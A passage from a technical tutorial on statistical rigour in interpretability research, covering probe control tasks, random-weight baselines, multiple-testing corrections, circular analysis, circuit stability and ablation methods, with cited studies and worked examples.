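The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one with a hidden layer can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words. Dropout, a common way to stop a network from memorising its training data, did not reliably help. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer.

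High selectivity doesn't rule out token identity as the explanation. Words with the same part of speech tend to have similar embeddings, so a linear probe can learn real tags from the words alone much more easily than random ones. Low selectivity is also ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% accuracy on a control task for a method that probes a model through a prompt. That would make the method the least selective of those compared, which contradicts the paper's other results. According to the paper, the vectors can still contain what the control task needs even though its labels are random. Success on the control task may therefore come from the representation as well as the probe.

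A control task can be adapted to the most likely confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning succeeds. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and a second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes had a higher AUC than the second control, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their performance.

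The equivalent of the second control for relevance is to shuffle labels among occurrences of the same vocabulary entry. A probe that only detects word identity would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels. The shuffle leaves labels unchanged for words that are always relevant or always irrelevant, so those words add nothing to the comparison.

### Random directions and rotations

Comparing a direction that is claimed to separate the groups with random directions is fair only if the direction was chosen without using the data. Suppose relevant and irrelevant tokens have the same distribution, with 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1. In the invented data set, the group means typically differ by about 0.03 standard deviations along a random direction. Along the direction from one sample mean to the other, they differ by about 2.0, because that direction adds up the sampling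 noise in all the coordinates. On new tokens, the difference along that same direction would be zero on average. Researchers should therefore test a fitted direction on held-out documents and compare it with directions fitted in the same way to shuffled labels.

Random directions can also be too weak a baseline when a few coordinates account for much of the variance, because those coordinates then dominate most random projections. Sampling directions in proportion to the variance of the data, or whitening the data first, gives a baseline on a comparable scale.

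*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations as a possible null model. Rotation mixes the coordinates, so it is a suitable baseline for claims about particular coordinates, but not for a whole-vector test at the same layer. It preserves distances, so the MMD with a Gaussian kernel and the energy distance don't change, and a linear probe can undo the rotation by rotating its weights.

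### Networks with random weights

The remaining baseline uses networks with the same architecture but random weights. The researcher runs the whole analysis on $B$ of these networks. The p-value follows the permutation formula, with random networks in place of shuffles, so 20 networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 randomized networks and ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set.

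Linear probes used BERT's average activation over each of 1,000 sentences to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. The trained network did much better than random guessing at every layer. It did not differ significantly from the random networks at any layer, although its advantage over them tended to grow in later layers. At the 0.05 level, a non-significant result means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one.

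A network with random weights still gives different words different vectors, so averaging these vectors over a sentence gives a result that reflects which words it contains. A probe can therefore learn from labelled examples that "awful" is negative.

Probes again used BERT's activations, this time to predict the part-of-speech tags of individual tokens in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, the only layers where probes did significantly better than on the random networks. Even there, the improvement over the random networks was much smaller than the improvement over always guessing the most common tag.

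**Place coordinates.** Probes predicted latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160M on place names. Here the 100 baselines kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the transformer blocks. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains) of about 0.45, far better than guessing. Random blocks reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did only slightly better than the random ones, but in the final layers the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline.

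The last figure shows that the difference is reliable, but not that it is large. Random networks can have nearly identical scores, and dividing a modest gain in $R^2$ by their small spread then gives a huge number of standard deviations. The paper concludes that the model learns to encode location beyond what the embeddings contain, but most of the decodable information was already there before the first block.

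In all three experiments, the baselines differ only in their weights. The sentences or place names stay the same, so the p-value does not show whether the result would hold for other texts. Testing that would also require resampling documents.

Each null model preserves some explanations of a difference and removes others.

| Null model | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The labels are related to something in the vectors |
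| Labels shuffled within each word | The vectors contain more about the label than the word does |
| One random label per word | The probe does better than it could by memorising arbitrary labels for words |
| Random directions | The chosen direction separates the groups better than an arbitrary one |
| All weights random | Training matters, including the training of the embeddings |
| Trained embeddings, random blocks | The trained blocks add to what the embeddings provide |
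| One block random | The training of that block matters |
| Partly trained network | The later part of training matters |

For a claim about a circuit, randomizing only the blocks and keeping the trained embeddings is usually more informative than randomizing everything, because a trained network can outperform a fully random one through its embeddings alone. Attention in the random blocks may still spread fairly evenly over the earlier tokens, which would leave a faint average of the preceding text in every vector. A flexible probe could then detect that a word has occurred before, even though the network has no induction head.

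A trained network may still contain the information even if the probe is no more accurate on it than on the random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against reading the part-of-speech result as evidence that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of that information is available from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the probe can recover it from both kinds of network. The test measures only how much more accurate the probe is on the trained network, and that difference can be zero when the word alone is enough to predict its part of speech.

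Equal probe accuracy on a trained and a random network also does not show that the trained network leaves the information unused. A trained network could read a word's part of speech from its embedding at every layer and rely on it for each prediction, while a random network passes the same information along without using it. The probe would be equally accurate on both, because it measures what a classifier can extract from the vectors, regardless of what the network's later layers do with them.

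## Testing thousands of units and reporting the best

A whole-vector test gives one p-value for a layer and does not identify the units responsible. To find them, researchers usually test every unit separately and report the ones with the strongest results. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features and none responds to relevance. Testing each at the 0.05 level gives about 819 false positives on average. If 100 features do respond and the test detects 80 of them, about 91% of the significant features are false positives.

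Correlation between features does not change the average number of false positives, but it makes the number vary more between data sets. Correcting for the number of tests limits false positives but does not correct the effect sizes of the units that pass.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 16,384 features, a p-value must be at most 0.05/16,384, or about $3.05\times10^{-6}$, which corresponds to a z-score beyond 4.67. This keeps the familywise error rate, the probability of any false positive across all the tests, at or below 0.05.

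The guarantee holds however the units are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But the correction is stricter than necessary when units are alike. If the features formed 1,000 groups of identical copies, there would be only 1,000 distinct tests, and a cut-off of 4.06 would be enough.

The strict cut-off reduces power. In the invented data set, it lowers the chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations from 88% to 6%, assuming tokens are independent.

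*Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* recommends Holm's method as a simple improvement on Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It has the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The improvement is small here because after 100 rejections the threshold is only 0.6% higher.

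Such small p-values depend on the far tail of the null distribution, where approximations are least reliable. Even if the differences are exactly normal, a t-test on 100 document differences needs a cut-off of about 4.95, not the 4.67 that the normal distribution gives.

### Benjamini-Hochberg

A researcher who wants a list of candidates may accept some false positives if they are a small share of the list. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the rejected hypotheses:

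1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th smallest with $kq/m$, where $q$ is the chosen rate, such as 0.05.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the p-value is at or below this limit, and reject the hypotheses with the $k$ smallest p-values.

If 200 features pass, the limit is about 0.0006, or a z-score of 3.43, which is much easier to reach than 4.67. The rate is an average over repeated data sets, so it does not guarantee that at most 10 of these 200 features are false positives. When units are strongly correlated, most data sets may produce very few false positives while a few produce hundreds.

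*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proved that the procedure also works under a particular form of positive dependence. SAE features may not satisfy this condition. In a TopK SAE, for example, one feature's activity can suppress another's. A version valid under any dependence divides $q$ by $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m$, which is about 10.3 for $m = 16{,}384$ tests.

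*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the same rate with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations but have no additional link to the label. A regression predicts the label from the features and their copies together. Each feature's score is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its copy's coefficient. If a feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, its score is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive ones are false.

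Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 film-review sentences and an SAE with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M. The method examined only the 512 features with the highest average activation and selected 129 of them at a target rate of 0.1. Rare features therefore had little chance of being considered. The copies also came from a normal distribution, which poorly describes features that are mostly zero. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the 512 features carry no relevant signal, but a non-significant result does not establish this, because a feature that duplicates another can differ greatly between positive and negative reviews and still add nothing to the regression.

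### The maximum-statistic test

A permutation test can control the familywise error rate while taking account of how the units are correlated. For documents that contain both kinds of token, it works as follows:

1. Calculate one difference per document for every unit, and a t-statistic for each unit from its differences.
2. Choose documents at random and reverse the signs of their differences, using the same documents for all units.
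3. Recalculate every t-statistic and record only the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times.
5. For each unit, count the recorded maxima that are at least as large as its original absolute t-statistic. Add 1 and divide by $B+1$ to get the corrected p-value.

At least one unit exceeds a cut-off exactly when the maximum does, so a cut-off that the maximum rarely exceeds controls the familywise error rate. Reversing the same documents for all units preserves the correlations between them. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain imaging, does the equivalent by permuting complete images. If the 16,384 features were 1,000 groups of identical copies, the cut-off would fall to about 4.05, and the researcher would not need to identify the groups.

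The maximum-statistic test also needs far fewer permutations. The smallest p-value from $B$ permutations is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching the Bonferroni threshold takes at least 327,679 permutations for each unit. Even then, a unit passes only if no permutation gives a result as extreme as the original. The maximum-statistic test can give a corrected p-value of 0.001 with 999 permutations.

Leaving out the 1 in the p-value formula hardly matters in a single test, but it causes serious errors across thousands. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has an effect, about 30 of them get a p-value of exactly zero, which stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. With 16,384 features, about 16 would get a p-value of zero.

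The statistic has to be comparable across units. With raw differences in means, a residual-stream coordinate with a huge variance could produce almost every maximum, which would keep any other unit from passing. Dividing each difference by its standard error largely avoids this.

Taking the smallest p-value instead of the largest t-statistic puts units with different null distributions on the same scale, but it again requires many permutations. With 16,384 independent units and 10,000 permutations, at least one unit reaches the smallest possible p-value in about 81% of permutations, so no unit could be significant.

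None of these corrections deals with confounding, so a unit that responds to names can pass the strictest threshold, and so can a unit in a network with random weights.

### Why the best unit looks better than it is

If 16,384 units have no effect and their z-scores are independent, the largest z-score will be about 4 on average. In the invented data set, a z-score of 4 corresponds to a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. The usual 95% interval for the unit with that score would run from about 0.06 to 0.19, even though the true difference is zero.

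Real effects are also overstated, because a unit is more likely to pass a cut-off when noise raises its estimate. The table shows the average observed difference, in standard deviations, among units that pass, assuming independent tokens.

| True difference | Pass p < 0.05 | Average observed | Pass Bonferroni | Average observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35% | 0.084 | 0.1% | 0.158 |
| 0.10 | 88% | 0.107 | 6% | 0.163 |
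| 0.20 | Almost 100% | 0.200 | 94% | 0.204 |

The Bonferroni correction makes the exaggeration of effect sizes worse, because weak units need more luck to pass the stricter threshold. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in online experiments, where the bias grows with the noise and the selection threshold and shrinks as the true effect grows.

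### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists call this problem circular analysis, or double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. In 42% of the papers, at least one analysis used the same data to select part of the brain and to test it, in a way that could bias the result. The bias could be small or irrelevant to a paper's main claim, so they did not conclude that all of these papers were wrong.

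In one demonstration, researchers selected brain locations using all the data, then split the data to train and test a classifier. The classifier identified both the object a person was looking at and the task they were doing with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When the researchers selected locations without using the test data, accuracy on the real data fell to about 75% for the object and to chance for the task.

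In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They selected the region by comparing A with D, properly correcting for multiple comparisons, then used the same data to compare A with B. In 20 of 100 simulations, A appeared more active than B in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, four times the correct rate. The noise that made A look high in the selection also made it look high in the second test.

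A comparison of tokens can fail in the same way. Suppose a researcher selects the best of 16,384 features by comparing relevant tokens with random irrelevant ones, then, as a control, checks that feature by comparing the same relevant tokens with 1,000 near misses. Even if no feature responds to relevance, the second comparison has an expected z-score of about 2.8. The control appears to confirm the finding because both comparisons share the noise in the relevant tokens.

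### Held-out documents and corrected intervals

The simplest remedy is to select units on some documents and measure them on others. The estimate from the second set of documents is free of selection bias, and its ordinary confidence interval is valid. If the researcher selects several units, the correction for multiple tests only has to cover those units. The split has to keep related documents or templates together, for the reasons given earlier for clustering.

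Guo, Li and Chen (2026) follow this design in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They used 7,063 prompts to select features, applying Benjamini-Hochberg within each task, and another 1,755 to estimate the features' effects on the output. The ranking predicted those effects imperfectly. In one example, switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of the answer "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They disclose that they chose this example afterwards, using a rule that required a result favourable to their method, so it does not show how common the problem is.

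Splitting the data reduces power. Suppose a feature has a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations and almost all the others have none. A Bonferroni test on all 100 documents detects it 94% of the time. If the researcher instead selects the top 100 features using 50 documents and tests them on the other 50, correcting for 100 tests, the feature is detected about 81% of the time. But the effect size estimated from the second 50 documents is not inflated by the luck that helped the feature get selected.

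Cross-fitting uses every document for both selection and measurement, but in different rounds. The researcher might divide the documents into five parts, select a unit on four, measure it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for measurement. If the selected unit differs between rounds, the average of the results describes the selection rule rather than any one unit. The rounds also share most of their selection data, so their results are not fully independent.

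When no documents are left to hold out, the researcher can widen the intervals by replacing 1.96 with the corrected cut-off of 4.67. With at least 95% probability, the intervals then cover the true differences of all 16,384 units at once, including whichever one the researcher reports. The best of the inactive units would get an interval from about −0.02 to 0.28, which includes zero, but its centre is still above the true difference.

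Shrinkage moves the estimate itself. If true differences follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, the best estimate multiplies the observed difference by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}^2}.$$

With $\tau = 0.03$ and a standard error of 0.032, an observed difference of 0.20 shrinks to about 0.09. But if most units have no effect and a few have large ones, applying the same factor to every unit shrinks the large effects far too much. Mudd and colleagues therefore use a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, which makes the result less sensitive to the assumed distribution.

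Held-out documents do not fix the circular token labels described earlier.

### Choices that multiply the tests

A researcher who examines only one component can still run many tests. Choosing among 12 layers, two ways of pooling activations, three cut-offs for firing, four tests and two control groups gives 576 possible analyses. The researcher may run only a few of them, each prompted by the last result, and remember only the final one. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between preliminary plots and preliminary tests for months and lose track of which came first.

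Different analyses of the same data usually give similar results, so trying several raises the false positive rate less than running the same number of independent tests would. If no difference exists, the probability that at least one of 20 independent tests gives p < 0.05 is 64%. If the tests' z-scores have pairwise correlations of 0.8, the probability is about 22%, still more than four times the stated 5% level.

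*Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* proposes to correct for this with permutations. The researcher runs every variant of the analysis on each shuffled data set and records the smallest p-value. The smallest p-value from the real data is significant only if few shuffles produce one as small. As with the maximum-statistic test, adding highly correlated variants makes the correction only slightly stricter.

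This works well for choices such as the test or the pooling method, if every variant tests the same claim. Changing the control tokens changes the claim, so the researcher should report the results for random tokens and for near misses separately instead of reporting only the smaller p-value.

### How stable discovered circuits are

Two studies measured how much circuits change when researchers vary the data or the analysis. Both examined which connections a discovery method selects based on their effect on the output, rather than how activations differ between tokens.

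Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and completing a year with a later one. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeated the whole circuit discovery process on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits by IoU, the share of their combined connections that both contain.

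The average overlap was 0.561 between bootstrap samples, 0.790 between new data sets from the same source and 0.799 between paraphrased versions. Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than drawing new ones did, which is surprising because new data sets of the same size should vary about as much. The paper attributes the result to noise in the scores of individual connections. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. With a common approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

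Méloux and colleagues also changed the settings of the discovery method. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one IOI circuit had an overlap of only 0.071 with the most typical circuit. The two had nine and six connections, so they shared only one. All the IOI circuits in that comparison disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were poor explanations. On the year task, by contrast, six of the seven circuits had almost the same error, about 20%, even though some shared few connections.

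The study recommends reporting the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggests 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven analytic choices together, including the discovery method, the kind of ablation, the evaluation metric and the size threshold. Every option came from published work. The study covered only GPT-2 small on the IOI task. One discovery method did not run. Of the remaining 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

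A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations of choices gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in late layers. Even when both combinations used the same evaluation metric, the most influential choice, their statements differed 59.4% of the time.

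The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, but this figure partly reflects differences in circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections. In about 47% of pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap could not exceed 4% even if the larger contained all of the smaller. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. This is a better measure of the instability, but it is still high for a claim about where in the model a behaviour takes place.

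These numbers do not predict how stable a comparison of activations would be, but choosing the best units also means averaging noisy scores over a data set and keeping the highest. In the invented data set, if two units have true differences of 0.20 and 0.17 standard deviations and independent errors, the weaker one ranks higher about a quarter of the time. A researcher can measure this instability by repeating the whole selection on resampled documents and reporting how often each unit is chosen. Comparisons between analyses should keep the number of selected units fixed, because a list of 10 units can never overlap much with a list of 1,000.

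### Multiverse analysis and preregistration

Mahale's design is a multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. When comparing tokens, the researcher could plot the effect size from each combination and show which choices change it most. If the difference stays positive whether the comparison uses near misses or random tokens, and also holds in adjacent layers and under several reasonable cut-offs, it does not depend on one convenient choice.

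The share of analyses that agree depends on how many options the researcher includes for each choice and on which analyses fail, so it is not the probability that the claim is true. In Mahale's study, one of the four metrics accounted for 52% of the surviving results instead of the planned 25%, because the others often produced no circuit. A multiverse should leave out analyses with known mistakes, such as keeping first tokens that have massive activations.

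Preregistration limits the researcher's choices in advance. The researcher publishes a time-stamped plan that specifies the labels, units, exclusions, test and smallest effect of interest, and then reports any departures from it. Mahale also drafted an abstract for each possible outcome before the main run. The plan did not prevent every problem. In its pooled comparison, the discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones (73.2% disagreement against 67.7%), but among circuits of equal size they looked more stable (27.5% against 42.3%), so Mahale reported both comparisons.

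Multiverse analysis and preregistration both have drawbacks in exploratory work. A multiverse analysis multiplies the computing time, and a researcher who doesn't yet know what a unit does cannot write a useful plan for testing it. A plan made too early may commit the researcher to the wrong layer or a poor definition of relevance. Preregistration is also easy to abuse with public models and texts, because nobody can check whether the researcher ran the analysis before writing the plan.

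Interpretability researchers can get new text cheaply, whereas neuroscientists have to pay for every additional scan. An interpretability researcher can explore one set of documents freely, write a short plan for the few units that look promising, and test them once on documents collected afterwards. The report on the exploratory stage should still state how many units and analyses the researcher tried.

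## Whether the difference reflects function

A difference in activation can replicate on new documents, with the right standard error and controls for words and position, even though the unit has no effect on what the model writes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) explains that the texts on which an SAE feature fires suggest what it represents, but not how changing its value would affect later layers.

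### Four combinations of activity and need

In the simplest case, a unit is more active on relevant tokens and the model needs it there. Induction heads are an example, since blocking their attention pattern in Llama-3-8B hurt performance.

A unit can also be active on the right tokens without any later component using it. Suppose a head detects repeated words perfectly but writes the result along a direction that nothing later in the model reads. Its AUC is 1, but removing it does not change the model's output.

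Cases of this are hard to establish. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave two scores to SAE features from Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 vocabulary entries that its output direction favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," promotes an entry on the list. Features rarely scored high on both.

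One feature in layer 8 fired on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers evidently use this feature, so a low output score shows only that a feature does not promote its own word. A feature in layer 22 promoted "hair" with an output score of 0.81, but its input score was 0, so it was most active on other tokens. A researcher who labelled occurrences of "hair" as relevant could miss this feature.

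The model may also depend on a unit that is no more active on relevant tokens than on others. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on ordinary tokens and 0 on repeated words, and a later head copies only when that activation is 0. A search for units with higher activation on relevant tokens would discard this unit. Or suppose a unit is +1 throughout a prompt if Mary's name came first and −1 if John's did, and the model uses this only at the last token. The unit's distribution is the same on relevant and irrelevant tokens, so no two-sample test on it can detect its role. Both examples are invented, but *Circuit Breaking* (2023) makes the related point that a zero can be so unusual for a component that it sends a strong signal to the next one.

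Finally, other components may be able to compensate when a unit is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when language models recalled facts, removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found similar "backup heads".

| Unit | Activation on relevant tokens | Effect of removing it there |
|---|---|---|
| Active and needed | Higher | Large |
| Active but unused | Higher | None |
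| Needed but no more active | Same or lower | Large |
| Active but backed up | Higher | Small, unless the backup goes too |

Higher activation on relevant tokens is compatible with three of these rows, so it doesn't show which one applies. If activation is the same in both groups, the model may still depend on the unit, or the unit may have nothing to do with the circuit. Removing the unit resolves some of this ambiguity, but removing an unused unit can have the same effect as removing one whose role other parts of the model can take over.

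### Ablating the unit at single tokens

A direct test of function compares the effect of ablation on the two groups of tokens:

1. From each document, take the 10 relevant tokens and a random sample of 10 irrelevant ones.
2. For each of these tokens, run the model with the unit ablated at that position only, and record how far the log-probability of the correct next token falls.
3. In each document, subtract the average fall at the irrelevant tokens from the average at the relevant ones, and apply a one-sample t-test to the 100 differences.

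In symbols, the fall at token $t$ and the difference for document $k$ are

$$E_t = \log p(\text{next token}) - \log p_{\text{ablated}}(\text{next token}), \qquad D_k = \bar E_{k,\text{relevant}} - \bar E_{k,\text{irrelevant}}.$$

As before, the relevance labels must not come from ablating the same unit. Ablating one position at a time takes 2,000 runs instead of 100, but ablating every position at once would mix the effect of ablating the unit at a token with effects that reach that token from earlier ones through attention.

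Suppose the log-probability falls by an average of 0.30 at relevant tokens and 0.02 at irrelevant ones, and the per-document differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean difference is 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.38. The unit clearly matters more for induction, but this doesn't make it an induction unit. Each document has 10 relevant tokens, where the falls total 3.0, and 490 irrelevant tokens, where they total 9.8, so about three quarters of the unit's total contribution is to something other than induction.

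The measured effect of ablation also depends on the scale used for the output. Suppose ablation lowers the correct token's logit by 1 relative to its only rival. The token's log-probability falls by 0.62 if its probability was 0.5, but by only 0.02 if it was 0.99. A unit with the same influence everywhere can therefore seem to matter more where the model is less certain. When there is a natural rival, as in the IOI task, the researcher can use the difference between the two logits instead.

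A positive result may also partly reflect the difference in activation. If the unit is twice as active on relevant tokens, setting it to zero will have about twice the effect there, even if the output is equally sensitive to the unit on all tokens. The effect still shows that the output depends on the unit, which the activations alone could not show. To test whether the output is more sensitive to the unit on relevant tokens, the researcher can add the same small amount to its activation in both groups and compare the changes in output.

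Researchers need to ablate some components at a token other than the relevant one. To test the earlier head in the induction circuit, for example, they have to ablate it at the first "sat" and measure the effect at the second "cat".

### What to put in the unit's place

Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0, mean ablation with its average over a reference set of texts, and resample ablation with its value on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues for the last two because zero is an arbitrary value that can push the model far from its usual activations. Both remove information that varies across the reference set and keep whatever is constant.

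The table applies all three to two invented units. One has an activation of 11 on relevant tokens and 10 on all others. The other is the unit whose activation is +1 or −1 depending on which name came first, with both orders equally common.

| Replacement | Unit at 11 or 10 | Unit at +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Falls by 11 on relevant tokens, 10 on others | Becomes 0, a value it never has |
| Mean | Falls by about 1 on relevant tokens, hardly changes on others | Becomes 0, a value it never has |
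| Random other input | Usually falls by 1 on relevant tokens, rarely changes on others | Changes sign half of the time |

For the unit whose activation is either 11 or 10, zero ablation mostly removes the constant 10 and may damage every prediction. For the unit that signals a repeated word by dropping to 0, zero ablation gives the wrong answer because it changes the activation on every token except the relevant ones. Mean ablation would set this unit to 0.98 and block the signal.

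Studies differ on whether zero ablation or mean ablation does more damage. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that preserving performance required keeping more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean.

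Any of these replacements can mislead. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that nearly every intervention on a component produces activations that would almost never occur together in the model. The paper separates deletion, where later components lose information, from spoofing, where they receive misleading information. Changing the name unit from +1 to −1 is spoofing because −1, though normal for this unit, contradicts whatever other units record about the order of the names. Performance may then fall further than if the model simply lacked the information, which makes the unit look more important than it is. Optimal ablation reduces this exaggeration by using the constant that harms performance least.

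In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) replace a component's activation with its value on a counterfactual input, such as the same prompt with different names, because the component would actually produce that value. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they ran one circuit-finding method with different kinds of replacement and measured how far the circuits' behaviour was from the full model's. The distance was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.28 with means and 0.29 with optimal constants. They acknowledge that this comparison favours circuits found with counterfactual values, because the evaluation also used counterfactual values. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, the method identified the correct connections slightly better with means (an AUC of 0.78) than with counterfactual values (0.73). A researcher should therefore run the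 test with at least two kinds of replacement and report all the results.

### Backups

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much other components compensate for a missing head. For each head in Pythia-1B, it compared the head's direct effect on the output, excluding any effect through later components, with the change in the output after resample ablation. If a head directly contributes 1 to the correct token's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.3, later components have made up the other 0.7.

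The measurements covered a million tokens of the Pile, and each head's average used the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers had backups, but these compensated only partly, so ablation still caused a small, noticeable change. With enough documents, the single-token test could therefore detect such a head, but it would underestimate the head's effect.

Detecting a perfect backup requires ablating both components together. Suppose a later component takes the larger of two heads' outputs, and both are 1 on relevant tokens. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the result by 1. Mueller and colleagues note the same limitation in methods that score connections one at a time. Searching for backups soon takes a lot of compute, because GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 10,296 pairs of heads, and a function may have more than one backup.

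### Important for one task or for every task

Ablating a unit can hurt performance on relevant tokens because the unit is important for everything the model does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests for this with tasks instead of tokens. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, ablated each circuit, and measured accuracy on its own task and on the other five. The specificity gap for a task is the accuracy lost from ablating its own circuit minus the average accuracy lost from ablating another task's circuit.

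For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, the gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one extraction method and 5.4 with another. For most tasks, removing these circuits did more damage than removing random components of the same number and type, so the circuits were important but not specific to their tasks. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific but less consistent. A median of 3.9% of an example's circuit belonged to the common circuit for its task, compared with 88.6% for circuits of heads and MLPs. The conclusions were the same with zero and mean ablation.

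The overlap between circuits also depended heavily on the extraction method. The two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had 0.56. The comparison with random components would not have revealed the lack of specificity, so a researcher making a claim about induction should also ablate the unit on tokens where other circuits matter, such as the last token of an IOI prompt.

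### Testing a whole circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned common claims about circuits into five tests. They ran a circuit alone by replacing everything outside it with zeros or with activations from an altered prompt, and knocked it out by replacing the circuit itself in the same way.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Reference distribution |
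|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit scores higher than the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | A coin with at most that much bias |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Shuffled scores |
| Minimality | Removing a connection changes the score more than removing an irrelevant one, over 90% of the time | Connections from random paths added to the circuit |
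| Sufficiency | The circuit matches the model better than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | 100 random circuits of a chosen size |
| Partial necessity | Knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random one at most 90% of the time | 100 random circuits from the whole model or from outside the circuit |

In the equivalence, independence and minimality tests, a circuit passes if the test does *not* reject the null hypothesis. The caption of the paper's results table reverses this, but the appendix and the p-values make the correct reading clear. For sufficiency and partial necessity, a circuit passes if the test rejects the null hypothesis, which requires at least 96 wins against the 100 random circuits.

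Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two were synthetic circuits in small transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. The induction and docstring circuits came from small attention-only models. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a program's documentation. The IOI and greater-than circuits came from GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes a year with a later one.

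| Circuit | Inputs where it beats the full model | p-value for independence | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (both) | None, the scores are identical | 1.000 | Yes |
| Induction | 3% | 0.669 | Yes |
| IOI | 24% | 0.01 | No |
| Greater-than | 7% | 0.000 | No |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | Unclear |

None of the four discovered circuits was equivalent to its full model. The main text reports that the docstring circuit passes the minimality test, but the appendix leaves it off the list of minimal circuits and describes fewer than half of its connections as significant. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of the IOI circuit with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

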